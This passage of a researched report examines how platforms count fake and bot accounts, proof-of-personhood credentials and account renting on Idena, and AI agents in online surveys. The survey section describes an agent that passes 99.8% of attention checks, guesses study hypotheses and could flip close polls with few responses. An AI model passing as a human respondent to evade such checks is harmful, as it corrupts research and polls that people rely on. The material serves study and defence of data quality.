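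Facebook used to publish separate estimates for duplicate and false accounts. For the end of 2021, it estimated that duplicates made up about 11% of its monthly active accounts and false accounts about 5%. A council that wanted to know how many people used Facebook would have needed to allow for both.

Meta attributes the increase from its previous figure to a change of method. It had added new signals and given more weight to an account's recent activity. There may have been more bots too, but the two published figures aren't enough to tell. Meta can also see less of what users do on WhatsApp, because encryption hides most of it.

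### Removed accounts and remaining accounts

Most other recent disclosures concern accounts that a company has caught, or give only a total.

| Company | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Less than 5% of daily active people, late 2025 | False users remaining |
| X | About 550 million users, March 2026 | Total users |
| Reddit | About 100,000 bot accounts a day, March 2026 | Removals |
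| TikTok | More than 700 million fake accounts, first half of 2024 | Blocked accounts |
| LinkedIn | Running totals of fake profiles stopped | Blocked and removed accounts |

The TikTok figure comes from *You've Been Arguing With an Internet Bot* (Fowler, 2026), which also mentions LinkedIn's reports and repeats an older statement by Meta that about 4% of its monthly users are fake. That 4% can't be compared directly with the figure in Meta's filing, because the filing's figure covers daily users and excludes anyone with a genuine account.

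Removals can rise because more bots arrive or because the company gets better at catching them. The number of removals is also little help in estimating how many bots remain. If the number of bots is steady, the number present that will eventually be caught is roughly the number removed each day multiplied by how many days each one lasts. MediaPost's *AI Threatens Ad Quality, Rewrites The Internet* reports 100,000 removals a day at Reddit, and Reddit's *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* gives 121.4 million daily active users. If each bot lasted a day, about 100,000 would be present at any time, or 0.1% of daily users. If each lasted 30 days, there would be three million, or 2.5%. These estimates exclude bots that Reddit never catches.

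In 2022, Twitter said it was removing a million spam accounts a day and estimated that fewer than 11.5 million remained among its daily users. Both could be true, since a company can catch many accounts before they do anything.

Reddit's figures for July 2026 cover activity as well as accounts. Each day it was blocking 23 million views of spam, catching about 25,000 posts and comments, and cancelling nearly 2 million inauthentic votes, according to 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026). Reddit prevented those 23 million views, though the headline of Hutchinson's *Reddit reports more than 23M daily spam views* (2026) could suggest that users saw the spam. Reddit caught about 80 false votes for every post or comment, so someone who looked only for suspicious posts would miss most of the manipulation it found.

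X has dropped the upper limit on fake accounts that Twitter included in its definition of an account. SpaceX now owns X, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines a "supported account" as a "human, bot or similar account" that logged in to X or its chatbot, Grok. The total may include active fake and spam accounts, and the count of daily posts may include posts by AI. Social Media Today reports that X had about 550 million users in March 2026, up from 520 million in December, but these totals don't show how much of the increase came from human users.

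Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy* (2026) treats the definition as an admission that bots almost certainly produce a lot of X's activity. That goes too far, because a company can include bots in a total without having many of them. But it is fair to complain that Musk disputed Twitter's 5% figure and now runs a company that defines its accounts this way.

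People sometimes mistake figures about AI content for figures about false accounts. *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Pangram, the firm behind the AI-text detector discussed earlier, found signs of AI in 41% of long LinkedIn posts. Many of those posts may come from real people who asked a model to write them.

Platforms also remove content by mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, and calls this "enforcement precision." Precision usually means the share of removals that were correct, but Meta's denominator includes everything it left up. With hundreds of billions of items, 0.1% could still be hundreds of millions of wrongful removals. In its next reports, Meta plans to use AI tools to measure how common harmful content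 is, which may make the results hard to compare with earlier ones.

### Labels and checks introduced in 2026

On 25 March 2026, Reddit announced that it would label permitted automated accounts "[App]", keep removing spam and ask some users to verify that they are human (PPC Land, *Reddit bots threaten ad quality*, 2026). Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that these requests will be rare and will go to accounts that seem automated, and that accounts that fail verification may be restricted. Reddit's first verification methods were passkeys and face recognition on the user's own device, and it was considering World ID, a personhood credential.

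In Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, Reddit says it wants users to know when they are talking to a person. The labels should help with declared bots. Counting the labeled accounts would give only a minimum for automation on the site, because an operator who wants an agent to pass as a person has no reason to apply for a label.

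Reddit's verification requests won't produce an estimate of the human share either, because Reddit sends them to suspicious accounts. Reddit could learn more by sending the same request to a random sample of accounts, although some people would ignore it and some owners would complete it for their agents.

X has instead published some of the evidence that only its staff could see before. Since November 2025, anyone has been able to check the country or region an account operates from. Fowler gives the examples of MAGA Nation, an account with nearly 400,000 followers that was listed in Eastern Europe, and Republicans Against Trump, which had almost a million and was listed in Austria. This can expose someone who poses as a local, but a real person may still run the account. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) describes how X also spent 24 hours in July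 2026 posting live updates on its campaign against chatbot spam. The updates showed some of the ways spammers adapt, but not how many chatbots remain.

### What EU law opens to outsiders

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires most online platforms to publish their average number of monthly active recipients in the EU every six months. A recipient is anyone who posts on the platform or sees what it displays, with or without an account. Platforms should count a person who uses both the website and the app only once where they can. They are allowed but not required to leave out bots and scrapers, if they can do so without further tracking of individuals. Two platforms can therefore both follow the rule and publish totals that aren't comparable.

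The law can also give platforms a reason to report a low count, because those with at least 45 million recipients in the EU face stricter duties. A company with 46 million recipients, two million of them bots, might include the bots in the figure it gives advertisers and exclude them from the figure it gives EU regulators. Comparing the two figures, after allowing for their different definitions, could help reveal this.

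The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors have access to internal data, so they could in principle draw a fresh random sample of active accounts and have their own staff review it. The Act requires platforms to consider how inauthentic and automated use affects the risks they create, but it doesn't require them to publish an estimate of how many accounts are false, so a platform can pass an audit without producing one.

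Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data for studies of these risks. To check a company's estimate, they would need a random sample of the accounts it counted, the reviewers' verdicts and enough of the private signals to judge those verdicts. A company can object that releasing this data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. The security objection has some merit, because people who run fake accounts would like to know which signals reviewers use. The Act also gives qualifying researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

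Outsiders can run a much simpler check without special access by comparing a platform's claimed users with the number of people who could be using it. Meta acknowledges that its methods have sometimes produced more users than third-party data on the online population would allow. The extra users may be bots, but the excess could also come from errors in the population data or duplicate accounts that Meta failed to match. A total below the population limit can still be inaccurate.

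### Buying fake engagement

Researchers can also test a platform's defences by buying false activity for posts they control. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, did this in 2019 on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. For €300 it bought about 54,000 comments, likes, views and followers, and about four-fifths were still online four weeks later. It also reported a sample of the accounts to the platforms, and 95% of those were still active three weeks later.

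Bought accounts are known to be fake, like the agents that researchers plant in surveys, so a platform could measure its reviewers' sensitivity by mixing some into the random sample without telling anyone. The result would apply only to the kind of account on sale.

The results date from 2019, and platforms and sellers have changed since. The method is still useful because anyone can repeat the purchases on the same terms and see whether false activity now lasts for more or less time.

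### What a price can reveal

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in December 2025, tracks the cost of opening fake accounts on more than 500 platforms. Many platforms send new users a code by text message, and sellers rent out phone numbers that can receive it. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. At the British price, verifying 10,000 fake accounts by text message would cost about $1,000.

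The price is a rough measure of how much a phone check deters a Sybil attack, but it leaves out the cost of running the accounts and replacing those that the platform removes. If a false vote costs *p* and the platform cancels a share *d* of them, each surviving vote costs *p* / (1 − *d*). Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) cites a seller who advertises Reddit upvotes at $0.02 and calculates that lifting a planted post into the range that chatbots quote would take 20 votes, or about 40 cents. If Reddit cancelled 90% of the votes, 20 surviving votes would cost $4. The $0.02 is an advertised price, and only a test purchase would show how many votes last.

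The price of fake accounts doesn't measure how much manipulation takes place. Accounts may be cheap on one platform because sellers supply millions of them, and just as cheap on another because few people want them. Multiplying the price by the number sold would give the size of the market, but sellers seldom publish reliable sales figures, and the market excludes accounts that operators create for themselves.

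Changes in price are ambiguous too. The Cambridge researchers found that the price of fake accounts rose 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the month before national elections. They suggest that demand rises because these apps can show a user's phone number, so anyone posing as a local needs a local number. Prices could also rise because platforms made their checks stricter, which would mean fewer fake accounts rather than more.

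## Proof of personhood and what a count of verified people shows

Proof of personhood is any method of showing that an account belongs to a real and distinct person, ideally without revealing who. A website could use it to count people instead of accounts. Anyone can pass a text-message check in Britain for about ten cents by renting another phone number. Proof of personhood relies on something harder to get twice, such as a passport, an iris scan or a place in a test that everybody takes at the same moment.

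What the count means depends on which of four claims the method supports:

- Presence: a human is there at the moment of the check.
- Ownership: the account belongs to a human.
- Uniqueness: each human has only one account.
- Control: that human decides what the account does.

An account can pass some of these tests and fail others. Someone with three verified accounts meets the test of ownership but not of uniqueness. A student who verifies an account and then sells the password no longer controls it, even though it passed every check. The council considering the four-storey flats needs uniqueness for its headcount, and it needs control if the opinions are to be the residents' own.

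| Method | Presence | Ownership | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government ID | Only if the holder appears in person or on reliable live video | Yes, if the document is genuine and really theirs | Yes, if each person has one number and somebody checks for reuse |
| Iris scan (World ID) | At the scan, and again at any later face check | Yes, at enrolment | Yes, if the comparison with earlier scans works |
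| Social graph (BrightID) | No | Probably, since acquaintances vouch for the person | Weakly, since separate circles can vouch for the same person |
| Simultaneous test (Idena) | During the test, if software can't pass it | Yes, at each test | Mostly, since few people can take two tests at once |
| Phone number | No | Weakly | No |
| Payment card | No | Weakly | No |

Control has no column because none of these methods establishes it.

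Government documents are good evidence only when somebody can check them properly. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) warn that AI tools can produce a selfie of any person holding a driving licence, and that criminals can buy photos of real people holding up their passports. The chip in a modern passport is harder to fake because it holds data that the issuing state has signed.

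World ID comes from World, formerly Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. A football-sized device called the Orb photographs a person's irises, and the system compares the result with earlier scans. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that Zoom is adding a blue badge for callers with a World ID, whose phone cameras check them against their Orb record. This check adds evidence that the person who was scanned is present on the call. The badge is also meant to signal that callers are who they claim to be, which is a claim about identity as well as personhood.

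BrightID uses a social graph, a map of who knows whom. Envisioning, a technology directory, describes it as a network where people prove they are unique without revealing personal data or paying fees. Vouching is better evidence that a person exists than that they have only one account because, as Adler and colleagues point out, someone may be able to get a separate credential through each of several social circles. Phone numbers and payment cards are weaker still. People can get around card checks with virtual cards, and fees burden poorer users but don't deter the most profitable operators.

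The timing of personhood checks matters when there is no central record to search for duplicates. Bryan Ford, a computer scientist, argues in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) that if people can take a check whenever they like, one person can take it repeatedly and keep many identities valid by renewing each in turn. Douceur had found the same weakness in computer networks. Ford favours "pseudonym parties", gatherings held at the same time where each attendee gets one token, because nobody can be in two places at once.

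### A credential from enrolment to expiry

A personhood credential lets someone pass one of these checks once and use the result on many websites. Adler and colleagues, whose group included OpenAI and Microsoft staff, require that each issuer give a person at most one credential and that nobody be able to trace what the holder does with it, even if issuers and websites pool their records. They state that they do not endorse World ID or any other scheme.

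Suppose a state issues credentials to people with tax numbers, the council accepts them, and a resident wants to comment on the flats.

1. Enrolment. She proves to the state that the tax number is hers. Her phone creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it sends to the state.
2. The check for duplicates. The state looks up whether anybody has already used that tax number. If not, it marks the number as used and adds her public key to a list of valid keys. It doesn't need to record which key goes with which number.
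3. The zero-knowledge proof. When she opens the comment form, her phone proves the statement "I hold a private key that matches some public key on the list". A zero-knowledge proof convinces the other side that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so the council learns that she holds a credential but not which one.
4. The pseudonym. Her phone combines her private key with the website's name to produce a code that is always the same for that site. If she tries to register again, the council sees the same code and can refuse.
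5. Expiry. The credential lapses after a set time, and she has to show again that she is entitled to one.
6. Revocation. If she loses her phone, the state cancels the old credential and issues another.

The site counts people by their pseudonyms. Let *k* be her private key, *s* the name of the site and *H* a function that is easy to compute but not feasible to reverse. Her phone sends the pseudonym *N* = *H*(*k*, *s*), along with proof that *N* came from a key on the list. *N* differs between sites because *s* does, so two sites can't match their records. If the council used the name of each consultation as *s*, it could count her once per consultation without being able to link her views on the flats to what she wrote about parking last year.

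If a renewed credential comes with a new private key, the phone will produce a new pseudonym, and the holder could comment twice. Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage from theft, but if a consultation outlasts them, it may count some people more than once unless the design carries over the old pseudonym.

Revocation is in tension with privacy, because a state that has kept no link between tax numbers and keys can't tell which key to cancel. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or credentials that expire so quickly that losing one matters little. They also warn that if replacement is too easy, people can use it to obtain a second credential.

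The whole design relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break state-of-the-art cryptography. According to the paper, they could do neither in 2024. As AI gets better at mathematics, whether it can break the cryptography has to be reassessed for each scheme.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that nobody has to depend on one. This weakens uniqueness, because a website that accepts three issuers lets one person open up to three accounts. On that website, 300 verified accounts could belong to anywhere from 100 to 300 people. Accepting issuers that serve separate populations, such as the residents of different states, narrows that range.

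### Idena's hidden operators

The best evidence on control comes from Idena, a network that set out to give every person one account, one vote and an equal reward. It runs on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by its members' computers. From its launch in August 2019, all members took a test at the same time every one to three weeks. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of pictures in two orders, and only one order told a story.

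The test worked as a filter against software. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020), a review of such schemes, concluded that AI at the time could not solve the puzzles but questioned whether that would last. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that bots had not succeeded in creating fake accounts up to May 2022. AI models now read images far better, so this result is weak evidence of how well the test would work today. Anecdotally, a few people could probably manage two accounts within the two minutes, and very rarely three.

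Idena had also made accounts hard to sell. It locked up a fifth of each account's earnings, and withdrawing that money destroyed the account's verified status. A seller could take a buyer's payment, withdraw the locked money and leave the buyer with an unverified account. The rule did little against renting, where the real person came back for every test and the operator ran the account in between.

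People rented out their accounts. Ledger entries showed many accounts sending their rewards to the same address at the same time. In December 2020 a Russian operator admitted to finding more than 500 people who would take the tests for local currency, and an operator in Indonesia later turned out to have over 1,400 paid accounts. Some participants used altered software that hid their own private keys from them. Photographs from an Egyptian operator showed children taking part.

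In March 2021 Idena let accounts join openly declared pools, partly to make these groups visible. By May 2022 large pools held 61% of accounts, up from 22% eleven months earlier, while the share of accounts in no pool fell from 62% to 27%. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. In all of them, accounts acted together or in quick succession and passed their money to the operator, which suggests that the operator held their private keys. Grouping pools that were linked by transfers left 23 separate operators.

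| May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The 23 operators | At least 40% | About 48% |
| The three largest of them | About 19% | About 24% |

The 40% is a minimum, because smaller pools may have worked in the same way. The ledger can't show what the participants had agreed to, so a member who handed over her keys to save trouble would look the same as one who never knew she had any. Ohlhaver and colleagues believe most were "puppets", since they saw almost none of the advertising and complaints that a market in honest account management would produce. This inference is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. One of the three authors founded Idena and two hold its tokens, which would give them a reason to play the problem down rather than exaggerate it.

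The network had far fewer decision-makers than verified people. Of its roughly 15,000 verified accounts at the time, about 4,000 were outside any pool and the rest belonged to about 550 pools. The network therefore had at most about 4,600 separate operators.

The price of a verified person was low. A pseudonymous essay, *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services*, proposes judging a scheme by what it costs an attacker to obtain each additional identity. Ohlhaver and colleagues put median wages at $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, and the length of a test at 15 to 30 minutes. At those wages, keeping 1,000 people verified would cost between about $180 and $1,090 per test, plus the cost of recruiting them. Nobody knows what the participants were paid, but the median reward per account was $14, so an operator who paid local wages would have kept nearly all of it.

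Idena's one partial defence was to give each pool a single vote. Large pools held 61% of accounts but only 2.4% of votes, while accounts outside any pool held 89% of the votes. Counting operators instead of accounts works only for pools that declare themselves. An operator could also withdraw accounts from a pool and regain their votes after three rounds of tests.

Ford had pointed to this weakness two years earlier. He wrote that simultaneous tests seem to rest on the assumption that an attacker works alone and can be in only one place at a time. An attacker can get around this by hiring other people. Adler and colleagues expect a similar problem with personhood credentials where websites don't limit their use. People in "authentication farms" would verify accounts and then hand them to AI agents.

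Outsiders could detect Idena's operators only because the ledger was public. A credential that gives its holder a separate pseudonym on every website, and hides its use even from the issuer, would conceal the patterns that exposed these operators. Stronger privacy protection therefore makes it harder for anyone to learn how many of a scheme's accounts are rented.

### Whether the person or her agent acted

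When the resident's phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, the council learns only that something with access to her private key produced it. The proof is equally valid whether she filled in the form herself or an agent on her phone did. Adler and colleagues give the example of a dating site that forbids agents. The site would struggle to detect a user who signed up with a real credential and then let an agent write the messages, and would have to look for signs such as an account that is active at all hours.

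A face scan with every comment would show that the verified person was present when the comment was submitted, but not that they had written or even read it.

Some schemes launched in 2026 take the opposite approach and have agents declare themselves. In March, World released AgentKit, a set of tools that lets verified people "delegate their identity to AI agents" (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). World calls such an agent "human-backed", meaning it can prove that a unique real person stands behind it without revealing who, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. According to Unchained, a user sets one up by connecting a verified World ID through World's software, generating an API key (a string that works like a password for programs) and linking an agent such as Claude Code or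 Codex.

This could help with counting. If one resident sends forty agents to the council's website and all of them carry his pseudonym, the council can count him once. A headcount needs this link between agents and the people they act for, and the council has it as long as it turns away agents that carry no proof. The link shows only that he connected the agents to himself at some point, not that he knew about the flats. A person who rents out an ordinary account could presumably rent out a linked agent too.

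Other proposals record what the person allowed their agent to do. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a signed credential with which a user permits her agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. An equivalent for the council might allow an agent to submit one comment on one planning rule before Friday. That would distinguish a resident who asked her agent to object to the flats from one who gave her agent a standing instruction to comment on everything.

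Google's protocol for agent payments goes further. It ties the user's signed authorisation to the contents of one transaction, so the authorisation doesn't fit any other (*Provable Authority*, 2026). A council could similarly ask residents to sign the exact text of a comment. A valid signature would be evidence that the resident had approved those words, as long as the agent couldn't use her signing key by itself. The dispute over delegated participation includes how much weight an approved comment deserves.

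These chains become fragile when agents delegate to other agents. *HDP* (2026) observes that an agent at the end of a chain has no standard way to check whether a human authorised its instructions, or within what limits. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, found that the widely used OAuth standard handles one step of delegation well but not several in a row. They add that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so under any standard, proof of what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. Many organisations can't tell their own agents apart, and in one survey the paper cites, 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

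*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 13 standards written specifically for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, of which two were final. Developers often use drafts, so the count measures how settled the standards are, not how many people follow them.

### How many people hold a credential

World, the largest scheme of its kind, had verified nearly 18 million people with the Orb by April 2026, against an original goal of one billion, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026). That is three times the six million sign-ups it announced in July 2024, but only about one person in 450 worldwide. People must travel to an Orb to be verified, so those verified are concentrated where World has placed Orbs. Nusca reports that financial firms adopting World ID, including Bain Capital and VanEck,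 will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff.

Regulators and a court have objected to how World gathers its data. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in May 2024 after finding that it collected more data than it needed. In December 2024 Bavaria's data protection authority, which supervises World for the European Union, ordered it to give users a proper way to delete their iris data. Brazil's regulator banned payment for scans in January 2025 because money could sway people's consent. Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete Kenyans' data in May 2025, partly because it had offered them cryptocurrency for scans. These rulings concern privacy and consent, not how well the Orb keeps out duplicates. The Brazilian and Kenyan rulings are still relevant to counting, because Idena's history suggests that paying people to verify also attracts operators who want a share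 of the payment.

The European Union is building a public alternative. A 2024 law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of December 2026. The wallet is a phone app that stores official documents and can reveal selected facts from them. Use is voluntary, but the largest online platforms will have to accept the wallet from users who want to log in with it.

The wallet will be good evidence of ownership, since a state backs each one. It is less certain to show uniqueness, because the law protects people's right to choose their own pseudonyms, and a freely chosen pseudonym doesn't stop one person from opening two accounts. A website that wants to count people would need either an identifying number, which would reduce privacy, or a wallet that produces only one pseudonym per site. The wallet also doesn't cover agents because, as Otsuka and colleagues note,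 its designers made it for citizens.

For some years, then, a forum's count of verified people will partly depend on where its users live. If one country launches a popular wallet in January and its neighbour is a year late, a Europe-wide consultation restricted to wallet holders would receive far more responses from the first.

### Privacy, exclusion and central power

Critics worry first about surveillance. People may speak less freely because they fear that what they write will be traced to them, even when the cryptography prevents it. Adler and colleagues accept this, and add that a credential doesn't stop websites from tracking people in other ways, such as by recognising their browsers. They reply that the likely alternative is worse, because institutions flooded with fake accounts may start demanding everyone's legal identity.

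Iris scans carry more risk because nobody can replace an iris. According to Nusca's newsletter, World's system creates no central database of individuals and encrypts their identities in a way that the company can't read. That partly addresses the risk, but any scheme that rejects duplicates must compare each newcomer with everybody already enrolled, so the information for that comparison has to exist in some form, however well World divides or encrypts it. The project also expects determined attackers to fool or compromise some Orbs, according to its own white paper, which Ohlhaver and colleagues quote.

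Websites can instead check legal identities, as South Korea required from 2007. Its largest sites had to match users to their national registration numbers before letting them post, although users could still appear under nicknames. By 2009 the rule covered every site with more than 100,000 visitors a day. In official figures, abusive comments fell from 13.9% of the total in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008, a change that could easily have had other causes. In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from the company that ran the Nate portal and the social network Cyworld. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law in August 2012. It found no clear fall in illegal posts, noted that users had moved to foreign sites, and held that the law restricted speech and exposed personal data.

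The law didn't prevent astroturfing either. South Korea's intelligence service admitted in 2017 that it had run as many as 30 teams of civilians between 2009 and 2012 to post in favour of the government, partly on portals that the law covered. Identity checks could not reveal that these people were posting on orders.

The data theft is weaker evidence against personhood credentials than the failure to stop paid posting. The theft hit companies that held names and registration numbers, which a website that accepts a well-designed credential never receives. But credentials would not have stopped the paid posting either, because they would have correctly confirmed that each civilian was a real and distinct person.

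The most important objection for measurement is that personhood credentials can exclude real people. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees often struggle to get or keep one. Adler and colleagues reply that 3.3 billion people lack a digital identity they can use for online transactions, and that some of them might find a personhood credential easier to get. They also recommend keeping credentials optional and accepting several kinds. Ford would instead give every real person rights of participation that don't depend on documents they can lose or have stolen. Making credentials optional lets more people take part in a forum, but a count of verified accounts still omits participants who don't have one.

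The last concern is the power that comes with controlling credentials. Noema's essay *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* calls these schemes "constitutional infrastructure" that will shape who can act and speak. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and an issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist. A website could not easily tell, since it sees only valid proofs from anonymous holders. Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, reports that the foundation behind World is funding its expansion by selling its own cryptocurrency. Adler and colleagues warn that this kind of arrangement can complicate the relationship between issuers and holders.

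They propose outside audits, open software and, above all, competition between issuers. This is a good answer to the political problem, but competition makes the count of people less accurate, because every extra issuer a website accepts raises the number of accounts one person can hold.

### What a partly verified forum can show

Most forums will have some verified accounts and many unverified ones. Suppose 300 of a forum's 1,000 accounts are verified, and the owners of six of them, or 2%, have rented them out. The people who verified the other 294 still hold them, so at least 29.4% of the forum's accounts are held by the person they appear to belong to.

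The remaining 700 accounts could still belong to real people, who may dislike iris scans, have no passport, or see no reason to verify. If all 700 are fake, the genuine share of all accounts is 29.4%. If all 700 are genuine, it is 99.4%. In general, if *v* is the share of accounts that are verified and *r* is the share of verified accounts that are rented, the genuine share lies between *v*(1 − *r*) and 1 − *vr*. Saying that 70% of accounts "failed to prove they are human" would be accurate only if all 700 had tried.

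The forum can raise the lower limit by inviting a random sample of unverified accounts to verify. Suppose it offers help to 200 of the 700, and 120 complete verification. That suggests about 60% of the unverified accounts, or 420, could do the same. Adding the original 300 and allowing for the same 2% of rentals, at least 71% of accounts belong to genuine participants, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The upper limit hardly changes, because the 80 accounts that declined could still be genuine. Offering money would persuade more people to verify, but it would probably also bring in more rented accounts.

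These estimates depend on *r*, which is the hardest figure to obtain. If rentals were as common as hidden control was on Idena, at 40%, only 180 of the 300 verified accounts would still be controlled by the people who verified them, and the original lower limit would fall from 29.4% to 18%. Surprise checks would flag accounts that had been sold outright, along with some whose owners had only lost their phones. They would miss people who were paid to come back and pass them, as Idena's participants did every few weeks. Trying to rent accounts would reveal the price, but not how many are already rented.

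A few rented accounts can also write a large share of the posts, as the 50 agents did in the earlier forum example, and every post would carry a verified badge. Limiting each credential to one comment per consultation would remove the advantage of posting more often.

With such a limit, a headcount can still show which side has the majority even if some accounts are rented. Suppose 180 verified residents oppose the flats and 120 support them, a majority of 60. Removing six rented accounts would lower the majority to 54 if all six were opposed, or raise it to 66 if all six were in support. If 120 of the opposing accounts were rented, the real residents would split 60 to 120 and the result would reverse. The council can therefore work out how many rented accounts it would take to overturn a result, here 61, and ask whether anybody would have paid for that many.

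That calculation covers only residents who chose to verify. If homeowners are more likely than tenants to have a credential and to oppose the flats, the count would overstate the opposition even if no accounts were rented.

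## Finding AI respondents in surveys

The council could survey a sample of residents instead of relying on those who choose to comment. Researchers often recruit through online panels, whose members answer questionnaires for small payments. Anyone can join an opt-in panel, and those who finish the most surveys earn the most, so some members rush or answer at random. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) found, before ChatGPT existed, that bogus respondents could shift approval ratings in opt-in polls by several percentage points. AI agents could make this much worse, and researchers disagree about whether they already have.

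### Three ways AI can enter a survey

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, separate three situations that people often treat as one:

- A person takes the survey and uses an AI model for some answers, usually the open-ended ones.
- A person gives an agent the survey link, and the agent fills in the whole questionnaire.
- An agent keeps up an identity inside a panel and completes one survey after another without a person's help.

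A resident who gives her survey link to an AI agent is delegating her participation. That might be acceptable in a consultation she would otherwise have ignored, but a survey needs her own answer because she represents many residents who never received the questionnaire. An AI agent that joins a survey panel as a member may not represent any resident, and one operator could run hundreds of these agents.

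AI-assisted answers are common on some survey platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded keystrokes, pasting and switches between browser tabs for 250 respondents in July and August 2025. They estimated from this behaviour that under 10% of respondents on Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, had used AI for at least one open-ended answer. On Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks, the estimate was over 80%. They had no independent record of who had used AI to check these estimates against. They saw no AI agents. Every respondent had an approval rating above 98% on their platform, so selecting people with high ratings offers little protection against AI-assisted answers.

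Asking people not to use AI seemed to work on Prolific, where none of the 50 respondents who were asked appeared to use it. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk lowered data quality. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025) also found that such restrictions reduced AI use but did not eliminate it.

### Westwood's agent

Much of the alarm about agents began with *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025). Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini model and gave each run a demographic profile and a memory of its earlier answers. The agent faced 20 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading, under each of 300 profiles. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials.

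Westwood's AI agent passed 99.8% of attention checks, which 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported as the share of the time that the agent "evaded detection". Researchers designed these checks to catch careless people and simple bots, and to save time, Westwood generated most of the answers without running the agent in a live survey. The result therefore shows that a model can answer these questions, but not that an agent can go undetected in a survey panel. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026) later supported the narrower finding, reporting that even small models running on a single computer passed the attention checks in every run of a test survey.

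A few AI agents could change which candidate leads a close poll. If a poll of *n* people gives one candidate a lead of *L*, adding more than *Ln* responses for the other candidate reverses it. In a poll of 1,600 people with a one-point lead, 17 responses are enough. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 added responses would have changed the leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. An operator would still have to get that many agents into the sample, all favouring the same candidate.

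Agents that take surveys only for the money have no candidate to help, but they could still bias an experiment. Westwood used an AI agent to repeat a study of whether people are more willing to support military strikes on countries that aren't democracies. The agent usually guessed the hypothesis, and its answers showed an effect 22 percentage points larger than the original human participants' answers did. Careless respondents, by contrast, tend to hide a real effect by adding noise.

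### The dispute over prevalence

Rothschild and colleagues reply that an AI agent can complete one survey much more easily than it can last in a panel. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep records of each member's devices and past answers and look for odd patterns across surveys, so an agent would have to build a believable history without standing out. Rothschild and colleagues correctly point out that Westwood never tested whether agents can do this. But Westwood claimed only that small numbers of agents could cause serious errors, not that agents dominate panels.

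Their complaint that Westwood withheld the code is partly fair. Westwood published the code that generates the answers but not the scripts that enter them into a live survey. Withholding the scripts makes misuse harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how the complete agent performs.

Andrew Gordon, who works at Prolific, and David Rothschild, who used to advise the company, wrote the reply with three others. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026.

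Gordon also led a field study funded by Prolific, and Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate on it. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood pointed to Prolific's financial stake and said that nobody could verify the results because the company had not made its detection tool available to outside researchers. Prolific had offered the tool to customers since February, according to Gordon (2026) in *Authenticity checks*, but customers who can use the tool don't necessarily know how it works. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) supports Westwood's broader point, finding that nobody had independently validated the platforms' defences against agents built to defeat them.

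### Two field studies

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person and on three commercial agents, then kept the five that few people and many agents failed. These were a measure of typing patterns, a set of questions that AI can answer but hardly any person can, two hidden instructions, and reCAPTCHA v3, which scores how likely a visitor is to be a bot. The researchers counted any respondent who failed at least one as possible AI.

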